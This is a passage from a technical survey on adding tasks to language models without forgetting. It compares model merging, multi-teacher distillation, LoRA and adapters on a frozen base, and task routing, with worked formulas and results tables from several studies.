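| Math specialist | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Code specialist | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Simple addition | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Average | 1.25 | 0.9 | 1.15 |
| TIES, keeping the two largest changes per task | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

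TIES drops the small code change to weight 1 and the small math change to weight 3, so the merged model keeps the math specialist's value for weight 1 and the code specialist's value for weight 3. On weight 2, the math change is 0.3 and the code change is −0.5. Their sum is negative, so TIES keeps only the code change, which leaves the merged value further from the math specialist's than the starting model's was. Averaging shrinks every change, including those that don't conflict. With ten specialists, a weight that only one of them changed keeps a tenth of that change.

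### Why merging needs specialists that stay close

If training changes the parameters only a little, a model's outputs vary almost linearly with them, and the effects of several task vectors simply add up. With larger changes the task vectors interact. Take a model whose output is the product of two weights, both 1 at the start. One specialist raises the first weight by a and another raises the second by b. The merged output is

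(1 + a)(1 + b) = 1 + a + b + ab

Neither specialist trained with the interaction term ab. If a and b are both 0.01, this term is a hundredth of either specialist's own effect, but if both are 1, it is as large as either effect. Doubling the length of both task vectors quadruples the interaction.

*Building Multi-Task Agentic LLMs via Two-Phase Distillation* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports both successful and failed merges. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, merging a math specialist and a code specialist lowered the math score by about two points and the code score by one to three. The researchers then merged four 8-billion-parameter specialists, two for customer service (airline and telecom) and two for games (sudoku and mastermind). The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

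| Model | Airline | Telecom | Sudoku | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 42.5 | 66.2 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Each task's own specialist | 53.5 | 85.9 | 92.8 | 77.3 |
| Average of all four | 38.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Task arithmetic on all four | 48.5 | 23.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Average of the two game specialists | – | – | 88.2 | 46.6 |

The airline specialist dominated the merge because its parameters had moved much further than the others'. Most of that movement came from supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning, a stage the game specialists did not have.

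In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) started from a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model that had been pretrained further, and merged six specialists that had each gone through large-scale supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. They measured recovery, the share of the specialists' average gain over the starting model that the merged model keeps. Averaging recovered 24 percent and TIES 42 percent. The specialists scored only 3.6 points higher than the starting model on average, so a one-point difference in score becomes a 28-point difference in recovery, and small differences in score look large.

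The averaged model kept 74 percent of the gain in business understanding but fell below the starting model on general reasoning and agent tasks. To find out why, Liang and colleagues moved the parameters gradually from the starting model to each specialist. Business understanding improved most near the starting model, while general reasoning and agent tasks improved little, or got worse, until the parameters were near the specialist's. Averaging six specialists with the starting model moves the parameters only a seventh of the way toward each specialist, and the rest of the movement comes from the other five.

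Merging did much better in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They merged five specialists in image-and-text tasks with equal weights, after dropping part of each task vector at random and scaling up the rest. The average score rose from 58.1 for the starting model to 67.6. Using the best specialist for each task would give 70.9, so merging achieved 74 percent of that gain. But the specialist for reading documents averaged 68.4 across all five tasks, higher than the merged model. It had trained on all the domains before specializing, so some of the merged model's breadth came from ordinary joint training. In Qiu's five-task study, where a TIES merge beat every trained model, the specialists had stayed very close to the model they all started from, and one of them also did unusually well across tasks.

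### Distillation from several teachers

Multi-teacher on-policy distillation keeps the specialists as frozen teachers and trains one student on its own answers. Each prompt has a task label that determines which teacher's token probabilities the student learns to match. The math teacher never receives a chat prompt, so the teachers' predictions don't have to agree.

If p(v) is the student's probability for token v and q(v) the teacher's, the usual loss at each position is the reverse KL divergence:

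KL(p ‖ q) = the sum over all tokens v of p(v) · ln(p(v)/q(v))

A version that needs less compute uses only the token the student generated and rewards it with ln(q/p), where p is the student's probability for that token and q is the teacher's. If p is 20 percent and q is 60 percent, the reward is ln 3, or about 1.1, and the token becomes more likely. If p is 50 percent and q is 5 percent, the reward is about −2.3.

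### Why the direction of the divergence matters

The forward KL divergence swaps the roles of p and q. It is large when the student gives little probability to outputs the teacher produces, while the reverse divergence is large when the student produces outputs the teacher almost never would. Supervised fine-tuning on answers generated by the teachers minimizes the forward divergence.

Wang and colleagues explain the difference with a toy example. The prompt is 0 or 1, and the model writes one reasoning token and then one answer token. The answer is right if it equals the prompt, but the model can base its answer only on the reasoning token. One specialist handles prompt 0 and always answers 0, and the other handles prompt 1 and always answers 1. Neither needs its reasoning token, so both choose it at random. Together they produce the texts 000, 010, 101 and 111, where the digits are the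 prompt, reasoning token and answer in that order.

In these four texts the reasoning token carries no information about the answer. The student that fits them best therefore chooses both tokens at random and is right half the time. Another student copies the prompt into the reasoning token and the reasoning token into the answer. It is always right, but it gives zero probability to 010 and 101.

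| Student | Right answers | Supervised loss on the specialists' texts | Reverse divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50 percent | ln 4, about 1.39 | infinite |
| Copying | 100 percent | infinite | ln 2, about 0.69 |

Supervised training favors the random student because the student must cover everything both specialists do. The reverse divergence lets the student settle on one way of answering that works for both prompts. But on-policy training can fail when the answer could be any of many tokens and the student starts by guessing. The student then almost never writes a 0 or a 1, so it only learns which wrong answers to avoid. In a simulation, supervised training alone got half the answers right, on-policy training alone got none, and supervised training followed by on-policy training got all of them.

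Wang and colleagues used the same two phases to combine their four specialists, ending with 30 on-policy steps. Telecom was the only task with large differences between methods. The table gives the probability that four attempts at the same telecom problem all succeed.

| Training | 8 billion parameters | 30 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom specialist | 67.8 | 76.4 |
| Supervised, all four tasks | 64.9 | 65.8 |
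| On-policy, all four tasks | 58.3 | 72.2 |
| Supervised, then on-policy | 69.4 | 74.7 |

Supervised training on the telecom specialist's answers alone nearly matched the specialist at both sizes, so the loss comes from combining tasks. In a test with only the two customer-service tasks, supervised training scored 57.9 on telecom. The score rose to 67.0 when Wang and colleagues removed the roughly 18 percent of tokens to which their final combined model gave a lower probability than the specialist did. This fits their account that the student can't reproduce every specialist's behavior at once.

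The paper's explanation of why on-policy training fails on its own is less convincing. The 8-billion-parameter model solved only about 2 percent of sudoku puzzles before reinforcement learning, and the student's only extra preparation was fine-tuning on customer service. On-policy distillation still raised the student's score to 93.9 percent, slightly above the specialist's. It fell short on telecom, where the student started from a much higher success rate.

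In the toy example, the direction of the divergence and the source of the text change together. Liang and colleagues varied them separately, and in their setting the direction mattered more. When the student wrote the answers, switching from the reverse to the forward divergence lowered recovery from 91.3 to 44.6 percent. Using the reverse divergence on answers written by the specialists recovered 24.2 percent, compared with 30.0 percent for a plain on-policy version.

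### Where the student starts and how the tasks share the loss

That plain version recovered less than the TIES merge, which required no training. Liang and colleagues reached 97.0 percent with a more elaborate procedure that starts the student from the average of all the specialists and the starting model. This average recovers little by itself, but it brings the student's likely next tokens closer to each teacher's. Starting from the unmerged model instead lowered recovery, measured before a final refinement stage, from 91.3 to 71.4 percent.

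The loss must also balance the tasks. Averaging it over all tokens gives the most weight to tasks with long answers, and answers averaged about 5,500 tokens in general reasoning but 1,100 in image perception. Recovery fell to 60.7 percent with token averaging, and performance on agent tasks ended below the starting model's even though those tasks got the largest share of the loss. Liang and colleagues instead average within each answer, then within each task, and then across tasks.

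A frozen copy of the merged starting point also acts as an extra teacher on prompts that the original model already solved. Without it, recovery was 60.8 percent because the student kept drifting. This teacher has much the same purpose as replay.

Chang and colleagues also found that the starting point mattered more than the details of training. Their unmerged starting model reached 66.5 after 50 updates, while the merged one went from 67.6 to 69.8. Starting from the document specialist gave 69.7, so a broad specialist was about as good a starting point as a merged model.

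### Nemotron-Cascade 2

The teachers can also be earlier versions of the student. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter open model from Nvidia that learned most of its tasks one after another. After supervised fine-tuning, it had about 180 steps of reinforcement learning on following instructions, then a mixed stage of about 70 steps on science questions, tool calling and structured output. Distillation came next, followed by more reinforcement learning on human preferences, long documents, competitive programming and software engineering.

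The training order was meant to limit interference between tasks. Instruction training came first because it lowered human preference scores, while preference training barely affected instruction following. Science questions, tool calling and structured output shared one stage because mixing them lowered no benchmark score and their answers took similar time to generate and check.

Careful ordering reduced forgetting, but scores still drifted as the number of training environments grew. Some stages made the model's answers less varied and its reasoning shorter, which hurt math. The distillation stage was meant to correct this with three teachers. The math teacher was the model from just after supervised fine-tuning, the preference teacher was that model after preference training, and the third was a checkpoint from the instruction and mixed stages. For math, distillation therefore restored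 an ability the model had before, much like the recovery stage in Qiu's experiment.

Distillation usually converged in 40 to 50 steps of 512 answers each. On a benchmark of difficult user requests, 52 steps of distillation raised the score from 71.5 to 85.5, while 160 steps of preference training reached 80.7. This comparison leaves out the steps that trained the preference teacher. On a math competition with only 30 problems, distillation reached 92.0 within 30 steps and reinforcement learning reached 91.0 after 25.

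### Other models that use the method

Several developers now use multi-teacher distillation as a standard stage of post-training. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek-V4, which had more than ten teachers. *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven specialists teaching a student that starts from a general fine-tuned model. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes four specialists that score only the tokens the student wrote. According to the report, this is enough because the student has already learned the basics of all four domains and stays close to its teachers.

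The MNN team at Alibaba used the same method for a model small enough for a phone. In *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026), they combined four specialists into a model with 300 million parameters to avoid both the competing updates of joint reinforcement learning and sequential training's dependence on task order. They chose the reverse divergence because a small student can't reproduce everything its teachers do.

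*IronLLM* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) compared distillation with merging on a model with 654 million parameters. Distillation beat a TIES merge on all 13 benchmarks, and the merge was worse than the general fine-tuned model on seven of them. But the distilled model lost much of the specialists' advantage in programming. On one programming test the specialist scored 70.1, the distilled model 46.3 and the merge 13.4. The same teachers then trained a second model with a simplified architecture, which merging couldn't have produced.

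### Joint training against distilled specialists

*KARL* (Databricks AI Research, 2026) compared distilling specialist models into one model with joint reinforcement learning. The model was an agent that answers questions by searching a document collection. One training task was to find a single item that meets many conditions, and the other was to write a report from many medical sources. The researchers trained one specialist on each task, then trained a combined model by supervised fine-tuning on the specialists' answers. They trained another combined model by reinforcement learning on both tasks at once, with roughly equal numbers of tokens.

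On the two training tasks, the distilled model averaged 69.1 and the jointly trained one 69.4. They differed more on four search tasks that neither had trained on, when the model could make several attempts in parallel and combine them. Parallel attempts raised the distilled model's average only from 59.4 to 59.6, while the jointly trained model went from 53.7 with one attempt to 59.6 with three and 62.7 with ten. The researchers conclude that joint training teaches more general ways of searching, while distillation teaches the model to imitate specialists. But the distilled model scored higher with a single attempt, so the results on these search tasks favor joint training only when the model makes many attempts.

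This student learned from texts the specialists had written, so the result doesn't show that on-policy distillation generalizes badly. There were also only two tasks, both about search, so joint training had little conflict to resolve.

### What each new task costs

Adding a task by this route means training one new specialist, which is a one-time cost, and then combining all the specialists again. If a specialist costs E and combining costs C per task, the task that brings the total to K costs

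E + K · C

Adding tasks one at a time until there are T of them takes T·E + C · T(T + 1)/2 of compute in total. This grows with the square of the number of tasks, as it does for replay with a fixed share per task, but C can be small. Liang and colleagues spent 550 GPU-hours combining six specialists, or about 92 per specialist. At that rate, combining the same six with a seventh would take about 640 GPU-hours. Because the specialists train independently, a developer can also wait until several new ones are ready and combine them all at once.

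Continuing from the model that already combines the old tasks may take less compute. Liang and colleagues did something similar in their refinement stage, when general reasoning still lagged. They averaged the general-reasoning specialist into the combined model and ran 10 more updates, using a frozen copy of the combined model as the teacher for most of the other tasks. This took 35 GPU-hours and raised general reasoning from 96.9 to 99.6 percent of the specialist's score. But it lowered another task from 100.2 to 96.6 percent unless that task's specialist also returned as a teacher. A new task would probably need more steps, because the lagging specialist had already taken part in the first round. The refinement also needed prompts for all six tasks.

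The developer must also keep every specialist. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining twelve, each with 250 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter they take up 6 terabytes, more than the GPUs can hold at once, so the system keeps them in ordinary memory and loads one at a time. Liang and colleagues have since extended their method to dozens of specialists. They report that a schedule long enough for the slowest tasks then takes a lot of compute, and that they haven't yet found a reliable way to tell which tasks need fewer steps.

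## Per-task modules on a frozen base

With per-task modules on a frozen base, each module is active only on its own task's inputs, and the developer doesn't combine the modules. In contrast, merging and distillation both produce one set of weights that must handle every task.

### Kinds of module

Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, trained agents on one video game after another. For each new game they added a whole new network, called a column, and froze the earlier ones. Layer i of column k computes

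h_i^(k) = f(W_i^(k) · h_(i−1)^(k) + the sum over earlier columns j of U_i^(k:j) · h_(i−1)^(j))

Here h is a layer's output, f is a simple nonlinear function, W holds the new column's own weights, and U holds lateral connections that let the new column use features learned in earlier games. Only the new W and U are trained. If every column has the same width, each U is as large as W, so K columns need about K(K + 1)/2 matrices per layer, or 55 for ten tasks. Rusu and colleagues compressed the lateral inputs to slow this growth. They also found that later columns used only a fraction of their capacity.

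Rebuffi, Bilen and Vedaldi (2017), in *Learning multiple visual domains with residual adapters*, kept a single image-recognition network and inserted small layers into it. Each inserted layer computes

x + α ∗ x

where ∗ is a convolution with filters one pixel wide. With C channels, α has C² parameters, compared with 9C² for one of the network's ordinary banks of three-by-three filters. A new dataset therefore adds about 11 percent to the network, and ten datasets together need about twice the parameters of one network.

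Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, adapted the idea to language models. Their adapter compresses a vector h of d numbers to m numbers, applies a nonlinear function σ and expands the result again:

h + W_up · σ(W_down · h)

An adapter that reduces a layer's d-dimensional output to m dimensions and expands it back has 2md + d + m parameters, including biases. In the larger BERT model d is 1,024, so an adapter with m = 64 has 132,160 parameters. Two in each of the 24 layers add 6.3 million, about 2 percent of the model. Houlsby and colleagues started the adapter weights near zero, so the network was almost unchanged when training began. With the best adapter width for each task, they averaged 80.0 on the GLUE benchmark, compared with 80.4 for separately fine-tuned copies. The shared model and its adapters had 1.3 times the parameters of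 one BERT, compared with nine times for the copies. According to the survey *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a single adapter per layer, placed after the attention block, works about as well as two.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, changed the existing weight matrices instead of adding layers. For a frozen matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, the layer computes

h = W₀x + BAx

B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is much smaller than d or k. Training changes only A and B, which have r(d + k) parameters. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 parameters, while A and B at rank 16 have 131,072 together, or 0.78 percent as many. B starts at zero, so the model's outputs are unchanged when training begins. BA has the same shape as W₀, so a developer can add it to W₀ and the model runs no slower. Adapters are extra layers that run in sequence, and in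 a test by Hu and colleagues on a GPT-2 model, they slowed the processing of single short inputs by 21 to 30 percent.

Soft prompts leave the model's weights unchanged and add learned vectors to its input. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021), the frozen model reads [P; X], where P is a list of p learned vectors and X is the input text as a list of vectors. With e numbers per vector, each task adds p · e parameters. A five-vector prompt for the 11-billion-parameter T5 model has 20,480. At that model size, prompts matched a model fine-tuned on all the tasks together, but on smaller models they fell short of full fine-tuning. A prompt also uses up part of the model's input length.

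Experts, the last kind, are usually much larger than the other modules. The table applies the formulas to Llama-2-7B, an open model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector.

| Module for one task | New parameters | Share of the base | Base plus ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy | 6.7 billion | 100 percent | 11 times the base |
| Experts with 20 percent extra capacity | 1.3 billion | 20 percent | 3 times |
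| LoRA on all matrices, rank 256 | 640 million | 9.5 percent | 1.95 times |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 16 | 40 million | 0.6 percent | 1.06 times |
| Two adapters per layer, m = 64 | 34 million | 0.5 percent | 1.05 times |
| Soft prompt of 100 vectors | 0.4 million | 0.006 percent | 1.0006 times |

### Why the old tasks cannot change

Let f(x; θ, φ_k) be the model's output for an input x from task k, where θ is the frozen base and φ_k is the module for that task. Training a fifth module changes only φ₅. The output for an input from the third task is f(x; θ, φ₃), which doesn't depend on φ₅, so it stays the same and backward transfer is exactly zero. This is true however similar the tasks are and whether or not their gradients conflict. In the two-weight example, a module could lower the first weight by 1 for the new input only, and the model would still apply the weights (1, 1) to the old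 input.

Rebuffi and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with adapters on ImageNet. Their network initially classified 59.9 percent of the images correctly, but fine-tuning it on one other dataset cut this to between 0.2 and 27 percent, depending on the dataset. A network with built-in adapters started at 59.7 percent and kept that accuracy whichever dataset came next.

The guarantee holds only if the base is frozen and the new module is off for old inputs. Signe Talla, Grave and Jégou (2025), in *Neutral Residues*, taught French to an English model with a billion parameters. When they froze the base but left ordinary adapters on for every input, the loss on English text rose from 0.663 to 0.720. With LoRA it rose to 0.770, and with full fine-tuning to 0.874. Freezing the base prevented most of the damage, but the adapters still altered what the later layers received on English text.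 A LoRA merged into the weights is also always on. Hu and colleagues suggest switching tasks by subtracting its product BA and adding another task's. Rounding can leave small errors each time, so it is safer to keep an untouched copy of the base.

Choosing the right module requires knowing which task an input belongs to. Rusu and colleagues assumed a task label. Rebuffi and colleagues trained a small network that identified the dataset from the image 99.8 percent of the time, but their ten datasets look very different from one another. A chatbot request may combine tasks, such as math and tool use. A dangerous request formatted as a tool call goes through the tool-use module, and there is no guarantee that the model will still refuse it.

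All shared parts must stay fixed, including those that change without a gradient. Batch normalization, common in image networks, rescales each feature using a stored average and spread, which the network updates as training data passes through. Suppose a feature averages 0 on old images and 2 on new ones, with a spread of 1 on both. Training on the new images moves the stored average toward 2, and once it reaches 2, a value of 0 from an old image enters the next layer as −2. Rebuffi and colleagues therefore kept separate normalization layers for each dataset. Language models mostly use layer normalization, which stores no averages but has trainable scales. Houlsby and colleagues trained new scales for each task as part of its module.

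Output layers cause a similar problem. If an old classifier gives two classes raw scores of 2 and 1, the first class has a probability of 73 percent. If the developer adds a third class to the same output layer and its raw score is 3, the first class drops to 24 percent, although no old weight has changed. Adding a special token for tool calls to a language model's vocabulary can have the same effect. Separate output layers avoid this, as does blocking the new token whenever the new module is off.

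Finally, a module fits only the base it was trained on. When Rebuffi and colleagues trained the shared filters on all ten datasets at once, they had to retrain the adapters to match the new filters. Average accuracy rose only from 76.9 to 77.2 percent, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 59.7 to 59.2 percent.

### A separate step budget for each task

With modules, a fifth task takes no steps from the other four. In the earlier example, the developer would train it for 25,000 steps without training the others further. In the earlier formula for effective steps, every transfer value t_ij between modules is zero, so a step on one task neither helps nor undoes progress on another. Lester and colleagues trained each of their prompts alone for 30,000 steps, so a ninth prompt would need its own training run but would take no steps from the first eight.

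Developers can also choose the other training settings separately for each task. Houlsby and colleagues used adapters with m = 256 for a large GLUE dataset and m = 8 for the smallest. Rebuffi and colleagues found that stronger weight decay on the adapters helped on small datasets and hurt on large ones. Tuning the decay for each dataset raised their average accuracy from 73.9 to 76.9 percent.

Each step can also take less compute than in full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) counts the multiplications for one N × N matrix. Full fine-tuning takes N² in the forward pass and 2N² in the backward pass. LoRA at rank R takes 2N² + 6NR in total, because it skips the gradient for the large matrix. With N = 4,096, this is 67 percent of the full fine-tuning total at rank 16 and 79 percent at rank 256. At rank 16, 25,000 steps take about as much compute as 17,000 steps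 of full fine-tuning. Compute doesn't fall in proportion to the number of trained parameters, because every step still runs the whole base. For example, training a prompt of 20,480 numbers means passing each batch forward and backward through all 11 billion parameters of T5.

### What a frozen base costs the new task

Training only a new output layer on the frozen base works badly. Rebuffi and colleagues did this for each dataset and got an average accuracy of 54.3 percent, compared with 76.5 percent for full fine-tuning. Also training the normalization scales, which are less than 0.1 percent of the parameters, raised accuracy to 71.8 percent. Their best adapters slightly beat full fine-tuning, so freezing the filters barely reduced accuracy on these fairly small datasets.

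LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning on harder tasks and larger datasets. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes et al., 2024) trained Llama-2-7B on programming or math, using up to 20 billion tokens of raw text in some runs and question-and-answer pairs in others. It measured learning with short programming problems or grade-school math problems, and forgetting with the average score on three tests of common sense and science. The table shows the best new-task score for full fine-tuning and for LoRA at rank 256.

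| Training data | New task, full | New task, LoRA | Old tests, full | Old tests, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 26.3 | 22.4 | 54.5 | 61.7 |
| Math, raw text | 29.3 | 20.3 | 61.3 | 61.6 |
| Code, question-and-answer pairs | 49.7 | 49.8 | 41.4 | 50.9 |
| Math, question-and-answer pairs | 64.2 | 63.4 | 55.9 | 56.7 |

The old-test scores don't always come from the same checkpoints as the best new-task scores, and the 50.9 is for rank 64. On raw code, LoRA needed 20 billion tokens to roughly match the score that full fine-tuning reached with 4 billion. LoRA uses 79 percent as much compute per step, so it needed about four times as much compute in total. On question-and-answer pairs, LoRA caught up with full fine-tuning only at high rank. After four passes through the code pairs, rank 16 scored 35.8 and rank 64 scored 41.7.

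Biderman and colleagues looked for a reason in how full fine-tuning changed the weight matrices. A LoRA would need a rank 10 to 100 times higher than usual to capture 90 percent of the variation in these changes. They point out that an equally good low-rank solution may still exist that full fine-tuning doesn't find.

LoRA was always on in these tests. If the developer turns the module off for old inputs, the old-test scores equal the base model's whichever method trained the module, so only the new-task columns matter. LoRA's lower forgetting is therefore no advantage in a modular system, but its slower learning is still a drawback.

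A LoRA that stays on tends to cause less forgetting than full fine-tuning. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found this even when both methods fitted the new task equally well, so the difference doesn't come only from learning less. But the paper also reports some LoRA runs with high learning rates that forgot more. In those runs the weight matrices had gained many strong directions that the pretrained ones lacked. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) adds a penalty, similar to elastic weight consolidation, on changes that the old abilities are sensitive to. With the penalty, scores on the old tests were about 4 percentage points higher than with plain LoRA. A stronger penalty reduced forgetting further but slowed or limited learning on the new task.

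### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Thinking Machines Lab tested LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, searching for the best learning rate in each condition. On instruction and reasoning datasets of the size common in post-training, high-rank LoRA followed the same learning curve as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank LoRA followed it at first but then fell behind, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened. LoRA also needed a learning rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning, so a comparison at equal learning rates would understate LoRA's performance.

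Hu and colleagues applied LoRA only to the attention matrices. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA learned clearly less there than on the feed-forward matrices, even with about the same number of parameters. LoRA also fell behind full fine-tuning at very large batch sizes, and a higher rank didn't help.

In reinforcement learning on math problems, even a rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab attributes this to how little information the training provides. A right-or-wrong reward gives at most about one bit per answer, so 10,000 problems with 32 answers each provide at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 LoRA on an 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million parameters, and earlier experiments suggest that a network can store about two bits per parameter. Supervised training provides more information, roughly one bit per token.

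The same estimate fits some of the results of Biderman and colleagues. Their 20 billion tokens of raw text carry about 20 billion bits. A rank-256 LoRA on Llama-2-7B has about 640 million parameters and can hold roughly 1.3 billion bits, so it should fall short, and it did. Their result on 73 million tokens of code pairs is harder to explain. A rank-64 LoRA could hold about 320 million bits, four times what the data contains, yet it scored about 8 points below full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab judged most of its supervised runs by loss, while Biderman and colleagues ran the generated programs, and a small difference in loss may correspond to a larger difference in how often the code works.

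A smaller reproduction by mlsquare, *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, reached similar results with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, including the tenfold learning rate. Its supervised runs used only 6,400 examples, so they are weak evidence about large datasets. A developer adding a task through reinforcement learning or a modest set of examples can therefore expect to lose little by using LoRA on a frozen base. A task that requires billions of tokens of new text, such as learning a new language, needs a much larger module.

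### Adding capacity for a new language

LoRA also doesn't enlarge the network when it stays on for all inputs, because the merged matrix W₀ + BA has the same shape as W₀. The model can represent only functions that full fine-tuning could also reach, and old and new knowledge must share the same parameters. Experts and adapters do enlarge the network.

Signe Talla and colleagues used experts with 20 percent extra parameters to teach new languages to two models, the English one with a billion parameters and Google's Gemma-2B. Training took 100,000 steps, or about 26 billion tokens. Each expert has a gate, so that the layer's output is

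FFN(x) + gate(x) · expert(x)

FFN is the model's own frozen feed-forward block. The gate is a learned score with negative values set to zero, so it can turn the expert off completely. On English text, an extra loss term penalizes any output from the expert. The gate therefore keeps the expert approximately off for old inputs and needs no task label.

Ten percent of the training data was English, which was needed to train the gate, so the new language didn't get every step. The English text came from Wikipedia, as a substitute for pretraining data that a developer may not have. The table compares this method with full fine-tuning, LoRA and ordinary ungated adapters, all trained on the same mixture. LoRA and the adapters also had 20 percent extra trainable parameters. The first two columns give the English model's loss after learning French (lower is better). The last two give Gemma's test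 scores, averaged over separate runs in French, Danish, Hungarian and Slovak.

| Method | English loss | French loss | English tests | New-language tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.663 | 1.175 | 53.2 | 37.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.811 | 0.758 | 47.3 | 42.6 |
| LoRA | 0.730 | 0.818 | 49.1 | 40.8 |
| Ungated adapters | 0.687 | 0.812 | 50.9 | 41.1 |
| Gated experts | 0.668 | 0.793 | 52.4 | 42.1 |

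The gated experts gained nearly as much as full fine-tuning in the new languages and lost less than a point in English, where full fine-tuning lost 6. With a lower learning rate, full fine-tuning did less damage, but it was worse than the experts in both English and French, with losses of 0.705 and 0.840.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the gate. Removing the penalty barely changed the gated experts' losses on either language, and changing its strength moved test scores by about a point with no clear pattern. The penalty alone did clearly worse than the gate alone.

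The protection is only approximate. Scores on English tests still fell by 0.8 points on average and by 1.7 in the Slovak run, whereas a module that was fully off would not change them. Each language also adds a fifth to the size of the model, and all these results come from adding one language at a time.

### Transfer lost through isolation

Each isolated module builds on the base but gains nothing from training the others. If code training went into a separate module, a math module would get none of the head start that Ding and colleagues saw. Isolation also prevents harmful transfer, so its net disadvantage is greatest when the new tasks are related and have little data.

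Progressive networks were an early attempt to get transfer without forgetting, using lateral connections. Rusu and colleagues measured the average score over training as a percentage of that of a network trained only on the target game. On variants of Pong, training only a new output layer on a frozen network reached 35 percent, full fine-tuning 181 percent, and a second column with lateral connections 209 percent. Part of the gain came from the larger network, since a frozen first column with random weights still gave 134 percent. On unrelated Atari games, the second column did no better than fine-tuning (132 against 133 percent), but it preserved performance on the first game.

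Razdaibiedina, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Progressive Prompts*, applied the same idea to soft prompts. For task k, the frozen model reads

[P_k, P_(k−1), …, P₁, x]

Only P_k is trained, and the earlier prompts stay frozen. An input from the third task still gets only the first three prompts, so adding a fourth task changes nothing for it. The test used 15 text classification tasks, learned one after another, with the task known for every input. The table gives the average accuracy for a version of T5, by number of training examples per class.

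| Method | 20 examples | 200 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared prompt, trained on each task in turn | 17.4 | 13.9 | 10.9 |
| Separate prompts | 69.8 | 75.2 | 77.0 |
| Progressive prompts | 76.2 | 78.7 | 79.5 |
| Separate fine-tuned models | 68.2 | 73.7 | 78.1 |
| One model fine-tuned on all tasks jointly | 70.7 | 72.5 | 76.3 |

Freezing the base doesn't prevent forgetting if the tasks share the trained part, as the results with a shared prompt show. Separate prompts prevent this forgetting, and letting each prompt build on the earlier ones (progressive prompts) adds 6.4 points with 20 examples per class but only 2.5 with 1,000. The joint model trained with smaller batches because of limited memory, which may have lowered its score. With BERT instead of T5, joint training beat progressive prompts by 0.6 to 3.4 points.

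In tests on pairs of tasks, the effect of learning one task before another depended on the pair. With five examples per class, learning to judge long movie reviews before short ones raised accuracy on the short ones from 58.2 to 84.4 percent. Learning one paraphrase task before another lowered the score on the second from 86.9 to 84.3. With full datasets, the average gain over six pairs was less than a point.

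Later tasks can't change the first prompt, so it never improves, and a task that would help many others should come early. Each T5 prompt in this experiment has 10 vectors, so inputs for the fifteenth task include 150 extra vectors. Other designs protect old tasks but make new ones harder to learn. *Beyond Anti-Forgetting* (2024), a study of models that answer questions about images, reports that one method with little forgetting lowered the score on a later task from 56.9 to 50.5, while a prompt method designed for transfer raised it to 58.8.

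Modules can also share a low-rank subspace. The change for task k is then B · C_k · A, where B and A are shared and each task has its own small matrix C_k. At rank 16, C_k has 256 parameters per matrix, compared with 131,072 for a separate LoRA on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. In 2025 Prakhar Kaushik and colleagues proposed a variant, EigenLoRAx, that extracts the main directions from existing adapters and trains only a few coefficients for a new task. This should work well when the new task resembles the old ones, because the subspace already contains the directions it needs. A task that needs other directions can't be learned within the old subspace. If training on that task changes B and A, every older module that uses them changes too, and the model can forget the old tasks again. Adding new directions beside the frozen ones avoids this, but each unfamiliar task then adds more parameters.

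## Choosing and combining modules when the model is used

A new module affects the old tasks unless it is off for their inputs, so a user, a separate component or the model itself has to choose the right module for each input. Some inputs also need several modules at once, even though no module was trained on the others' data.

The table lists the main arrangements.

| Who or what chooses | Retraining when a module is added | Old data needed |
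|---|---|---|
| The application names the task | None | No |
| One classifier for all tasks | The whole classifier | Yes |
| A separate score or prototype for each task | None for the old tasks | No |
| A learned mixing layer for each task | Only for old tasks that should use the new module | Only for those tasks |
| One learned mixing layer for all tasks | The whole layer | Yes |
| All modules together in the input | None | No |
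| The model loads modules itself | None, only a new entry in its list | No |

### Naming the task or detecting it

A translation app can attach the translation module to every input. In *Audio-AdapterFusion*, a study of speech recognition at Google, Ngai, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) describe this as common practice in production. The application puts a task label in front of the input, and the label selects the adapter. But they point out that the label is often unknown when people use the system. A general chatbot, for example, receives every kind of request in the same window.

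Without a label, a router has to detect the task, and its mistakes have a cost. If it picks the right module for a share a of the inputs, the expected score is

a · s_right + (1 − a) · s_wrong

In *Routing-Based Continual Learning for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Mohta, Ak and colleagues (2025) trained four LoRA modules for an 8-billion-parameter model that reads images and text. On the task of judging whether a picture supports a sentence, the right module scored 84.2 and the other three averaged 71.7. Sending one input in ten to a wrong module would therefore lower the score by about 1.25 points.

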